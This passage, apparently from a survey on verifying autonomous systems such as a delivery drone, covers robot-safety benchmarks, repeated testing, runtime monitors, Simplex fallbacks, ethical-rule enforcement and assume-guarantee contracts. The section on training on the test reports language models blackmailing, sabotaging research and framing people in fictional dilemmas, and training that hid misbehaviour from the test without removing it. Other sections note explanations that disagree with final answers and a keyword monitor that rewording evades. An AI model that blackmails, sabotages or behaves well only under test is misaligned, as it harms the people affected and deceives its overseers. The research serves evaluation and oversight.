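A live demonstration showed how much test results depend on the judges. The model plainly made a mistake when it prohibited a user from cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also prohibited cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues do not count the egg response as a failure, because people disagree about whether it is wrong.

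In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) removed most such disagreements from the next version, ASIMOV-2.0. Five people judged each written scenario and each video, and the researchers dropped those on which too few agreed. For images, they required at least 80% agreement that the picture contained an object the robot should not handle.

| What the model has to do | Size | Results in September 2025 |
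|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury in a written scenario | 319 scenarios | Three leading models averaged 92.3% |
| Predict how an action would affect the danger | The same scenarios | The top models scored 74% |
| Identify the last moment at which a robot could prevent an injury | 287 videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% of them |
| Point only to objects that the robot can handle safely | 164 images | Models broke the safety limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

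The models were much better at identifying a danger than at choosing actions within safety limits. A drone might describe a crowded street as dangerous and still land there, so engineers should score its choice of site as well as its description. The timing of that choice also matters, because the drone travels 7.5 metres in half a second.

Dropping the disputed cases makes the scores easier to interpret, but it removes many of the cases for which a system needs a principles layer. A high score means that the model agrees with people on undisputed cases. This is still worth knowing, since the drone must at least get those right.

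Google DeepMind introduced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model that controls a robot will:

- refuse tasks that violate the robot's operating limits
- trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- hold back tasks that the robot's movement software probably cannot do
- ask a human for help when an instruction or a scene is unclear

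These abilities are closer to what the drone needs, because they concern what the model does as well as what it recognises. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new robot-planning model stopped a humanoid robot when someone was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Hansen and Xu call it the company's safest robotics model. Yet Google DeepMind forbids customers to use it for safety-critical work, including transport (*Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). The drone's developers therefore could not use this model to choose landing sites, however well it scored.

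*ARC* (2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic as necessary but insufficient, because it checks a model under test conditions and does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Physical trials are also scarce. *LEASH* (2026) introduces a robot safety benchmark with 92 simulated tasks but only 13 on physical robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that existing tests of timely safety responses do not measure the full delay between an event and a real robot's reaction.

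### One try and sixteen tries

Fisher and colleagues define reliable software as software that meets its requirements consistently, and a single run of each scenario cannot establish that. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference repetition makes for 18 models. They used simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, rather than ethical questions. Each task has a known answer, so it is easy to tell when a model is inconsistent.

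The 544 questions form 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times. The researchers calculated the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. Suppose a model gets a question right in five of its six runs. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four of those runs leave out the mistake, so the model's score for that question falls from 83% on one try to 33% on four.

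| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 | All 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | Under 1% |

The last column is the single-try score raised to the 16th power. The actual results are better because mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes. Engineers can easily reproduce a landing that the drone always gets wrong, but a test with one run per scenario may never reveal an occasional mistake.

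Testing variants of a scenario matters as much as repeating the test. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a group of four questions, it usually got only one wrong. An assessor who picked one version of each scenario at random would miss three-quarters of such faults.

Some mistakes came from questions that resembled famous ones. A model might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed its key condition. The same mistake could easily occur with ethical dilemmas, since models have encountered many discussions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. A test could include a version in which the side track is empty. If the model still discusses whether to sacrifice one person, it is answering the familiar problem instead of the one it was given.

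The amount of reasoning allowed also affected consistency. At a low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra and two other models lost 18 to 20 points on the 16-answer score. If the drone has only a few seconds to choose a landing site, the engineers must test it under the same time limit.

The gap between one try and 16 may differ for ethical choices. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their results probably exaggerate how inconsistent models are on ordinary tasks. Visual errors also account for 73% of the wrong answers, though the drone depends on vision too.

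### Training on the test

When the drone fails a scenario, its developers will probably train it on similar scenarios and test it again. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4. Their tests were fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goal. It misbehaved in 22% of cases.

The researchers generated similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in them, which reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

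However, this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. Anthropic had trained its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on.

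Training worked better with another set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives good advice without having to make the choice itself. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better in the audit. Training can therefore improve behaviour beyond the test, but a better test score is good evidence of this only if the training examples did not resemble the test.

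The scenarios held back for testing the drone should therefore include unfamiliar kinds of choice as well as new versions of familiar ones. If the developers trained the drone on forced landings, for example, the held-back set should also include a customer who asks it to hover outside a neighbour's bedroom window. Each time the engineers adjust the drone in response to the results, the set becomes a little more like training data and less useful as a test.

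Publishing the scenarios can also make them unusable as tests, since a future model may learn from them. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training predated publication of the dilemmas, so those models could not have learned about them.

### What a pass supports

The 1,200 simulated landings cover only 50 independent situations, each repeated 24 times, so n in the 3/n bound is 50. If the drone chooses acceptably in every landing, the engineers can be 95% confident that it would fail the test in fewer than about 6% of situations, provided they drew the 50 scenarios at random from the emergencies that it will meet in service. Using n = 1,200 would lower the bound to 0.25%, but that would be right only if the landings were 1,200 independent situations.

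Nobody has a list of future emergencies from which to draw scenarios. If the engineers devised the scenarios themselves, a pass supports only the claim that the judges found the choices made by this version of the model acceptable in these kinds of emergency. The claim is also limited to the instructions, sensors and reasoning time used in the test. A pass is good evidence that the drone has no common fault in forced landings by day over the towns in the simulator, but weak evidence about landings at night or in snow, and almost no evidence about requests from customers. A scenario test covers only the combinations of available sites that somebody included, whereas model checking an explicit ethical ranking can cover every combination.

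A passed test is also no longer valid once the model changes, and the drone's developers may not control when that happens. During Kelly and colleagues' project, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that rents a model over the internet therefore needs a guarantee that the version will stay the same, or it has to repeat the test whenever the provider replaces the model.

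### The model's reasons

A language model can explain its choice, but the explanation is another output of the network and may not describe what determined the choice. It therefore may not supply the evidence that the ethical Turing test lacks. Kelly and colleagues found 42 failures in which a model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. A drone could likewise write that people come first and then choose the busy street.

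A model's answers about itself can also depend on the wording of the question. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Those models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think".

Jindal and colleagues trained models to reason about a robot's physical limits before answering, and these models outperformed all the leading ones on the study's safety tasks. This is evidence that reasoning first can improve a model's choices, but not that what a model writes is a complete account of its reasoning.

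Engineers can test an explanation by treating it as a prediction. If the drone's explanation is that it chose the field because the field was empty, they can add people to the field and rerun the scenario. If the drone still lands there, either it did not detect the people or the explanation was wrong.

If the drone lands among people in a test, engineers with access to its network can check whether the network detected them. They can train a probe, a small program that predicts whether there are people at a landing site from the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes an image. If the probe finds no sign of the people, the network probably failed to detect them. If the probe does find them, the network had the information but gave it little or no weight.

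A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so engineers have to change the relevant activations and check whether the landing site changes. They can do this even when the drone has chosen correctly. If changing the activations for grass moves the landing site but changing those for people does not, the drone has passed for the wrong reason.

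## Runtime monitoring and enforcement across the layers

Engineers gather most of the evidence from proofs, model checking and scenario tests before the drone's first delivery. After that, a propeller may wear, a market may open in a previously empty street, or a supplier may replace the model that chooses landing sites. A runtime monitor can catch some of these changes because it checks the flight in progress against a formal specification. It needs neither a complete model of the town nor access to a neural network's internals, so engineers can attach one at any layer. Its usefulness at each layer depends on how early it gives a verdict and what the drone can still do in response.

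### From events to verdicts

Suppose that near the hospital the drone must have a good position fix and valid clearance, both now and one second from now. With ∧ for "and", the requirement is

□[0,1](goodFix ∧ clearance)

The numbers in brackets limit "always" to the current second and the next. The monitor receives both facts once a second and evaluates the formula starting at each second of the flight.

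| Second | Good position fix? | Clearance? | What the monitor reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | No | False for second 0 |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Nothing yet |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | True for second 1 |
| 3 | No | Yes | False for seconds 2 and 3 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Nothing yet |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | True for second 4 |

At second 0 the drone has no clearance, and no later reading can change that, so the monitor reports "false" immediately. At second 1 both facts are true, but the monitor has to wait for the next reading. When the drone loses its position fix at second 3, the formula is false for both second 2 and second 3, and the monitor reports both verdicts together. *Runtime Monitoring*, part of the manual for the monitoring tool R2U2, gives a longer trace for a formula of the same form.

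Without a time limit, a monitor can never report that "eventually the aircraft turns right" is false, because the aircraft might still turn. With a limit of ten seconds, it can report "true" as soon as the aircraft turns but "false" only when the ten seconds are up, and the two aircraft may have collided by then. Engineers can add a second formula with a five-second limit as a warning.

They can also write the requirement about the past. "Whenever the drone enters, it has received clearance in the last two minutes and no withdrawal since" refers only to events that have already happened, so the monitor can immediately decide whether it holds. Runtime enforcement needs formulas like this for any action it may have to block, because it must reach a verdict before the action occurs.

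### Monitoring rules and physics with R2U2

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) runs on board and reports verdicts on time-bounded formulas about the past and the future. *R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, Rozier and Jones, 2025) lists its deployments, which include NASA's Robonaut2 robot, several unmanned aircraft, a sounding rocket and a small satellite.

According to Fisher and colleagues, R2U2 can monitor the rules layer directly, but to monitor the reactions layer it has to run alongside a model of the system. For example, it can check the drone's clearance rule by comparing a few true-or-false facts, whereas checking that the drone is braking properly requires a model to work out how fast it should be slowing down.

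Sensor noise then forces a choice between speed and accuracy. Suppose the drone should brake at 5 m/s², and each speed reading may be wrong by up to 0.5 m/s. Over 0.2 seconds the drone should lose 1 m/s, but the two readings could show a loss of anything from 0 to 2 m/s. The monitor's estimate of the braking rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 10 m/s², which is useless. Over a full second, the estimate would be between 4 and 6 m/s². That is accurate enough to detect serious brake trouble, but a drone that started at 15 m/s would travel about 12.5 metres in that second.

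A wrongly configured monitor can be worse than none, because it can give false reassurance. R2U2, for example, counts time in steps. If an engineer writes a ten-second limit as [0,10] and the monitor takes ten readings a second, it checks a one-second limit instead. Aurandt and colleagues warn that R2U2's effectiveness depends heavily on correct configuration, and they built their playground partly to help users with this. Users can step forwards and backwards through a recorded run and see when each verdict appears.

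### Handing control to a simpler system

A verdict is only useful if something acts on it. The best-known arrangement at the reactions layer is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha (2001). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. An unverified high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A safe controller does something much simpler, such as stopping. A safety monitor selects which controller runs the machine.

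The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. For the drone, the test in the stopping proof can serve as the switching rule. A neural network flies the drone as long as the distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds the distance needed to stop after one more round. Otherwise the safe controller brakes. The main attraction of this design is that the engineers no longer have to prove anything about the network.

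A runtime monitor has to allow for the worst the network could do before the next check. The stopping proof assumed that the drone keeps its speed or brakes, but an unverified network might accelerate. If the motors can add at most 3 m/s² and the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, a drone at 15 m/s could reach 15.6 m/s and cover 3.1 metres before braking starts. It would then need another 24.3 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to take over 27.4 metres from an obstacle instead of 25.5, which is still within the drone's 30-metre detection range.

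Nesti and colleagues tried the design on two machines. For an inverted pendulum, whose equations are simple, they could calculate a region from which the safe controller always recovers. For a wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner, they found it too hard to write equations for every unsafe situation, so they set limits on speed and distance to obstacles. They report that the design handled unsafe behaviour by the learned component in both machines. However, the rover's switching rule depends more on the engineers' choice of limits than the pendulum's rule, which is based on the calculated recovery region.

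They also keep the two controllers apart on the same chip. Neural networks usually run on large software packages that vary in timing and give attackers many ways in. The safe controller and the monitor run in a separate, more predictable part of the system, so they can take over even if the network's commands arrive late.

Switching between controllers can also cause problems. Suppose the drone approaches a wall and the safe controller brakes. The drone is now slower and needs less room to stop, so the monitor returns control to the network, which speeds up again. Repeated switching would make the drone lurch towards the wall. Engineers can prevent this by returning control only when the drone has, say, 10 metres more room than it needs to stop.

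A backup is also no help if it shares the fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy is still vulnerable to design faults that all the copies share, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors. If the drone's network and its safety monitor both rely on a camera that cannot detect glass, neither will brake for a window, but a monitor that uses radar might.

The Simplex design works well for stopping because a stationary drone is usually safe. At the rules layer, hovering outside the geofence may be an adequate fallback while the battery lasts. The principles layer has no simple fallback controller like this, because the drone cannot hover in an emergency.

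### Enforcing a care robot's rules

Researchers have nonetheless built enforcement systems for ethical rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* presents SLEEC@run.time, a system that enforces nine SLEEC rules on a humanoid robot. The robot helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre to exercise and keep to a diet.

The system runs in a loop, starting with a monitor that turns sensor data into conditions such as "the patient is not exercising". An enforcer works out which obligations follow from the rules, and an executor turns those obligations into tasks that override whatever the robot had planned. Operators can replace the rules while the robot is running, without changing the rest of its software.

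Its developers interviewed four academic experts in turn and revised the rules as they went. One expert suggested a rule for patients who complain of tiredness while exercising. Another refined the rule for starting a session, so that the robot asks before leaving the door open if the room is hot but the patient wants privacy. The experts disagreed about why the robot should withhold a patient's data without consent. Two thought that this protects the patient's autonomy, while a third considered it a legal requirement, and the developers agreed with the third.

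These interviews are weak evidence that the rules are right. The developers chose the experts by convenience, and all four worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC. Patients and nurses would be more likely to know what the rules overlook in a real rehabilitation centre.

To test enforcement, the developers generated 750 cases with random combinations of conditions and worked out which obligations should follow from each. The system gave the expected result every time. Obligations reached the robot an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and never took more than 104 milliseconds. The test shows that the system enforces its rules faithfully, but not that the rules require the right actions. It also doesn't show that a robot would recognise a tired patient, because the developers fed in the conditions and simulated the robot's perception.

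One of the nine rules illustrates the difference. When a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, in this order:

1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

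The program considers each exception only if all the earlier ones apply. A patient who completes every repetition and then develops chest pain therefore gets the next exercise after a minute. The developers chose this order so that the robot could tell low motivation from injury, and they say that its main program should handle severe physical problems. But a test of this case would pass if the robot showed the next exercise, because the test's expected answer comes from the same rule.

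The developers demonstrated only this one rule on a physical robot, a humanoid called ARI, and the prototype did not yet support time limits, including the one-minute wait.

### Fast enough for a landing, too slow for a motor

The delay matters differently at each layer. At 15 m/s, the drone covers about 1.1 metres in 76 milliseconds and 1.6 metres in 104. It can easily allow for this delay when it has several seconds to choose a landing site. But a control loop that adjusts the motors every 10 milliseconds would complete at least seven rounds before the verdict arrived, and the drone could have tipped over by then.

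Evaluating the rules took only 1.7 milliseconds on average. Most of the remaining delay came from passing messages between separate programs and over a wireless network to an external computer. A version built into the drone's own computer would probably be much faster, though the engineers would have to measure its worst-case delay.

In tests with 110 artificial rule sets, the time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so twice as many clauses took about four times as long. About half of the sets still took less than 300 milliseconds, including some with around 300 clauses. The care robot's rules have only 23 clauses, so size is unlikely to be a problem for ethical rules that people write by hand.

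Each layer should have its own monitor. A small, fast one can check the motors, while a slower one checks clearances and landing choices. But separate monitors can issue conflicting commands.

### When a monitor blocks the right landing

Suppose the drone's battery fails and it can reach the same three places as before: a busy street, parked cars that may have people inside, and an empty field within the hospital's geofence. Its ethical policy selects the field, but the drone has no clearance to enter the geofence. Another monitor, which enforces the clearance rule, turns it back at the boundary, and it comes down on the cars. Both components have worked as specified, but the monitor has put people at greater risk, which the drone's policy ranks as worse than an unauthorised crossing.

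NASA has worked on the same kind of conflict. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, describe an aircraft system called EVAA, which has separate monitors for hazards such as collisions with the ground, geofences and forced landings. A component called the "Moral Compass" selects the monitor request with the highest consequence. Its rules specify when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the aircraft. Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one complicated one because they are more robust and easier to verify.

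If the drone used this design, its forced-landing monitor would overrule the geofence monitor whenever more was at stake for people. That priority would depend on the consequences somebody had assigned to each request. NASA reports that the team could not complete its flight tests of EVAA during the pandemic, though the software did well in simulators. Hook and Skoog say that the standards body ASTM set up a working group to capture the idea, which led to the standard F3269 in 2017. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe a second revision of that standard, which covers ways to keep unmanned aircraft with complex functions within safe limits.

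Instead of choosing between two monitors, the engineers could have the geofence monitor enforce the version of the clearance rule that includes the exception for emergencies:

□(enterGeofence → (clearance ∨ emergencyCrossing))

Someone still has to decide what makes emergencyCrossing true. If the program that chose the landing site sets it, the monitor relies on the very component it is supposed to check. A faulty program could declare an emergency on every delivery. To check the exception independently, the monitor needs a definition such as:

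emergencyCrossing = mustLand ∧ (every reachable site outside the fence is worse than the site inside)

The clearance rule used to depend on two facts. Now the monitor needs information from all three layers.

| Part of the definition | What the monitor has to work out | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| The drone must land | Whether it can still hold its height | Reactions |
| A site is reachable | How far the drone can fly in this wind on a failing battery | Reactions |
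| A site is outside the fence | Where the site lies relative to the legal boundary | Rules |
| A site is worse | Who may be there, and how the policy ranks the possible harm | Principles |

In the example, both the street and the parked cars are worse than the field, so the monitor allows the crossing. It would also allow the crossing if an empty car park were nearby but missing from the drone's map. And if the program that looks for landing sites crashed and returned an empty list, "every reachable site is worse" would be true, because the list would contain no counterexample.

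An empty list can be correct, since sometimes there is nowhere else to land. The monitor therefore has to distinguish "no sites" from "no information" rather than reject every empty list. Zheng and colleagues recommend that components report "unknown" when their assumptions fail or their uncertainty is too high. This shows that information is missing, but the drone still has to land. Ordinary enforcement blocks an action when there is doubt about it, which is reasonable for a routine delivery. In a forced landing, though, blocking the crossing could injure someone in a parked car, while allowing it could endanger a helicopter.

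Even a correct exception can fail because of how a tool interprets it. The drone's SLEEC rule requires it to stay outside "unless clearance", followed by "unless emergencyCrossing". SLEEC@run.time would check emergencyCrossing only if the drone also had clearance, so it would block the justified landing. The engineers could avoid this by changing the first exception's condition to "clearance or emergencyCrossing".

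A monitor that checks less might work better in practice. It could use the drone's height and motor data to confirm that the drone cannot stay in the air, and check that the landing program has authorised the crossing and that a warning has gone to air traffic control. It would leave the comparison of sites to the ethical policy, which engineers can model check in advance. This would stop a program that declares false emergencies, but not one that chooses a bad site in a real emergency.

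### Several monitors, one verdict

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, studied simulated agents that use language models to plan tasks such as medical evacuations. One monitor checked locations, another checked the order and timing of events, and a third checked the content of text. Together, the three monitors caught every violation in the designed scenarios, but no single monitor or pair did.

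A permission may depend on all three kinds of information at once. For example, the drone might receive a genuine, recent clearance message for another landing pad. A monitor that checks only the time would accept the message. To reject it, the system has to combine the message's time and content with the drone's destination.

The combined system checks each action on a copy of its model of the world before allowing it. It gives one of four verdicts instead of two: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The middle two rest on a rule of thumb, and operators can choose whether to block a presumed violation or refer it to a person. The drone's engineers could use such verdicts to mark a landing site as "presumably empty", although a drone with a failing battery may not have time to consult anyone.

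Kekatos and colleagues also measured how enforcement affected deliveries in 400 simulated missions. The planning program was given its task but not the rules about releasing information. Without enforcement, it broke those rules in 77% of missions and completed every delivery. With enforcement, it never broke them and completed 85% of deliveries. Among the missions in which the system refused at least one action, about four in five still ended in a permitted delivery. In the rest, no permitted destination was available.

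The result is encouraging, but the researchers designed the scenarios around their own rules, and the text monitor used a fixed list of cues, so different wording could evade it. The guarantee also covers only actions that pass through the monitors.

The 15% of missions that failed did so safely, because a software agent can decline a task and do nothing. But if the drone has to come down and every reachable site breaks some rule, a monitor that rejects them all leaves the drone to break a rule anyway, at a site the system didn't choose.

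### Keeping a way out

Runtime verification comes closest to serving all three layers because it checks the situation that actually arises, so nobody has to foresee and model it. But it still needs a specification, and Fisher and colleagues call writing one the biggest bottleneck to using the technique successfully. When SLEEC@run.time has no rule for a situation, its enforcer produces no obligation, and an operator reading the output cannot distinguish a situation the rules don't cover from one in which the robot is behaving well.

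Late detection is easiest to deal with at the reactions layer. Physics makes the next few seconds predictable, so a monitor can act on a shrinking safety margin before the drone hits anything. At the rules layer, the monitor can similarly track the distance to a boundary, but it cannot predict when a controller will withdraw a clearance. At the principles layer, the monitor can check a landing site as soon as the drone selects it, but the choice may become wrong if someone then walks onto the field.

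Runtime monitoring and enforcement depend on sensing. If neither the drone's camera nor the monitor's own sensors can detect the children under the trees, the monitor will approve the field. The engineers therefore need to test the camera and the monitor's sensors together.

The lack of a safe fallback is partly a matter of planning. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier safety filters focus on immediate dangers such as collisions, and proposes checking whether a high-level command leaves the mission feasible. The drone's engineers could apply the same idea to landing sites:

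□(emptySiteInReach)

The drone must always be able to reach at least one site outside the geofence that it believes to be empty. If a failing battery leaves 20 seconds of power, then at 15 m/s such a site must lie within 300 metres, or less against the wind. Before each leg of the route, the monitor checks whether the drone would break this rule. If it would, the monitor makes the drone take another route or turn back while it still has full power, so that the drone solves a routing problem early instead of facing an ethical emergency later.

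The rule would make some deliveries longer and others impossible, since parts of a town may have no empty ground within 300 metres. It would also have prevented the dilemma over the hospital's field, because the drone would never have flown where its only choices were a street, parked cars and a forbidden landing site. It would help much less if the drone lost a motor and had two seconds of control left. The drone would then have to choose from whatever lay below it, and a monitor would have almost no time to correct a bad choice.

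## Combining evidence from different layers

By the time the delivery drone is ready for service, its engineers may have a stopping proof, a model-checked clearance rule, a set of scenario tests and several runtime monitors. Each covers one part of the drone or one kind of requirement. A regulator or an insurer wants evidence about the whole drone, which these separate results do not provide on their own.

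Engineers combine evidence in two ways. They can apply several techniques to the same component, for example by model checking the braking software, simulating it and then testing it in flight. If the results disagree, at least one must be wrong, so this mainly helps engineers find mistakes in their evidence. They can also use a different technique for each component and draw a conclusion about the whole system by joining the results with assumption–guarantee contracts, which state what each component guarantees if certain conditions hold.

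### One handover, three methods

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies three techniques to one task, in which a humanoid robot called BERT 2 picks up a table leg and hands it to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers required 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory and 60% in a research laboratory.

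The researchers began with a probabilistic model checker, which calculated a success rate of almost 100%. They then ran the robot's control code in 100 simulated handovers, and only 80 succeeded. The simulated robot often dropped the leg early, which the formal model did not allow for. Their automatic check would have missed these drops too, because it started only once all the sensor readings were right, so they rewrote it to start when the robot grasps the leg.

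Physical trials then showed that the simulator was also wrong. The real robot dropped the leg in 3 of 100 grasping trials, far fewer than in simulation. Ten volunteers attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. In the other 12, the robot failed to detect the person's pull seven times, failed to detect the person's hand three times, and dropped the leg twice.

The researchers used these failure rates to correct the other two methods. They gave the simulator more realistic physical properties and let the simulated person pull more gently. In 500 new runs, 87.8% of handovers succeeded.

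Putting the measured rates into the formal model hardly changed its result at first. The model let each sensor take new readings until all of them were right or 100 seconds had passed, so one wrong reading rarely mattered. But the researchers had measured failures per handover, not per reading. When they allowed one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 0.929 × 0.969, or about 90.0%. Accounting for the 2% of legs that were dropped lowered it to 88.2%, and including a rare software crash lowered it to 88.0%.

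| Method | First result | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Almost 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% | 87.8% |
| Physical trials | 88% | No correction |

The crash happened in one of the 500 simulator runs, when the control program stopped because the robot's motion planner did not respond in time. If the real robot crashes equally often, 100 physical handovers have an 82% chance of missing the fault.

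The researchers tuned two of the three methods to match the trials, so the results are not independent and their final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The trials alone give a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 94% for the success rate. Even that range is probably too narrow, because one volunteer accounted for four of the twelve failures. The researchers report an average of 87.9% ± 0.1%, but the ± 0.1% reflects how closely the methods agree, not the uncertainty in the success rate. Their main conclusion, that the robot is good enough for the laboratory but not for the factory, still holds.

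The mistakes that the methods exposed in each other are better evidence for the approach. The methods also covered different requirements. The formal model contained no speeds, so it could not be used to check whether the robot starts slowly. The robot broke this requirement in 20 of 98 physical tests and 63 of 500 simulated ones.

The trials never tested whether the robot keeps hold of the leg when the person is not ready, because the volunteers were always ready. The model checker gave this requirement a probability of 1. But the researchers had set the rate of false "ready" readings in the model to zero because none had occurred in the trials, and none could have occurred with volunteers who were always ready.

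A second technique may also need a simpler model. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell et al., 2022) describes earlier work on an inspection rover. The engineers could model check its route planner only on maps of up to 4 × 4 squares. They switched to a theorem prover, which covered maps of any size but only for a simplified planner, so neither result covers the original planner on a larger map.

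### Joining components with contracts

A contract has an assumption A about a component's input and a guarantee G about its output. Whenever A is true, the component must eventually produce an output for which G is true. Suppose component 1 sends its output to component 2. Engineers can join their contracts with this rule:

If A₁ → ◇G₁, G₁ → A₂ and A₂ → ◇G₂, then A₁ → ◇G₂

If each component satisfies its contract, and component 1 guarantees what component 2 assumes, then a good input to component 1 eventually leads to a good output from component 2. Similar rules cover a component that feeds several others or receives input from several.

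Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, illustrate the method with a planetary rover that has a vision system, a planner that proposes routes, an agent that picks a route and an interface to the motors. The agent assumes that every proposed route includes the goal, and guarantees that it picks the shortest. Engineers could model check the agent against this contract and test the vision system against a separate one. The paper is a short worked example and reports no trials.

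In *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020) formally verified the contracts of a similar rover's planner and agent. They then used the joining rule twice to conclude that a valid camera input eventually leads to the shortest obstacle-free route. This conclusion depends on the obstacle detector finding every obstacle. Because the detector may contain a learned component, the researchers would test it rather than prove it correct, but no number of tests can establish that it never misses an obstacle.

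In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) applied several techniques to a detailed simulation of NASA's Mars rover, whose agent visits three waypoints and skips any with dangerous radiation. They checked the agent with program model checking, the messages to the wheels, arm and mast with another model checker, and the agent's handling of sensor data with a program verifier called Dafny. The Dafny proof assumed, for example, that conditions are fine when the wind and radiation readings are both below 5. Runtime monitors checked whether the simulated rover matched these assumptions. The researchers left the task of linking the results for future work, so the study shows that different techniques can cover different parts of one robot, but not that the robot as a whole is safe.

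Luckcuck and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence for a simulated robot that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. They wrote contracts for four components and derived properties of the whole system from them by hand. They reviewed the code of the component that estimates the robot's position, because the simulator's sensors had no noise and a simulated test would have revealed little. They tested navigation by running 47 simulated trips and measuring how far from its target the robot stopped. The average was 21.4 centimetres, within the 25-centimetre tolerance they had set, so they concluded that the component met its contract.

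The worst trip, however, ended 43 centimetres from the target, so the component met the tolerance on average but not every time. The joining rule requires a guarantee that always holds. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that the link between each contract and the evidence for it is informal. Even if the logic that joins the contracts is correct, the evidence for one of them may be only approximate.

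### An error that passes through three contracts

The delivery drone's forced landing needs at least three contracts.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | It is daylight, the camera works and nothing blocks the view of any site | It correctly labels each site "empty" or "people" and gives positions to within 3 metres |
| Rule-following | The labels are correct, positions are right to within 3 metres and the clearance record is current | It permits a site inside the geofence only with clearance, or if every site outside is worse |
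| Landing choice | The labels and permissions are correct | It picks the permitted site that ranks best under the ethical policy |

Writing the contracts down exposes mismatches between layers. If rule-following needed positions to within 2 metres and perception could not guarantee that, the engineers would find out before anyone flew the drone. They would also notice that perception does not supply the clearance record, so the assumption about that record needs its own evidence, as with the expired clearance.

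Each contract also needs a deadline instead of "eventually". If perception takes 0.4 seconds, rule-following takes 0.1 and choosing a landing site takes 0.5, the drone travels 15 metres before it starts to turn towards it.

Suppose the battery fails and the drone can reach either a car park outside the geofence or an empty field inside it. There is a market in the car park, and awnings hide the shoppers.

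1. Perception detects nobody in the car park and labels it "empty". The awnings block the view, so one of perception's assumptions is false and its contract promises nothing.
2. Rule-following receives the label and finds an empty site outside the geofence. The exception for emergencies therefore does not apply, and it forbids the field.
3. Landing choice has one permitted site left, and sends the drone to the market.

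The rule-following and landing-choice components both met their contracts. The wrong label led to a wrong decision about the geofence, which ruled out the only safe site. An investigator who looked only at the final choice would find that the drone had no alternative.

Monitoring the three guarantees might not help. Luckcuck and colleagues built VANDA, a tool that turns contracts into runtime monitors. It monitors only guarantees, because one software component's assumptions are usually another's guarantees. But no component guarantees a clear view of the car park. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest separate monitors for assumptions about the surroundings, which would also help engineers tell a software fault from an unexpected environment.

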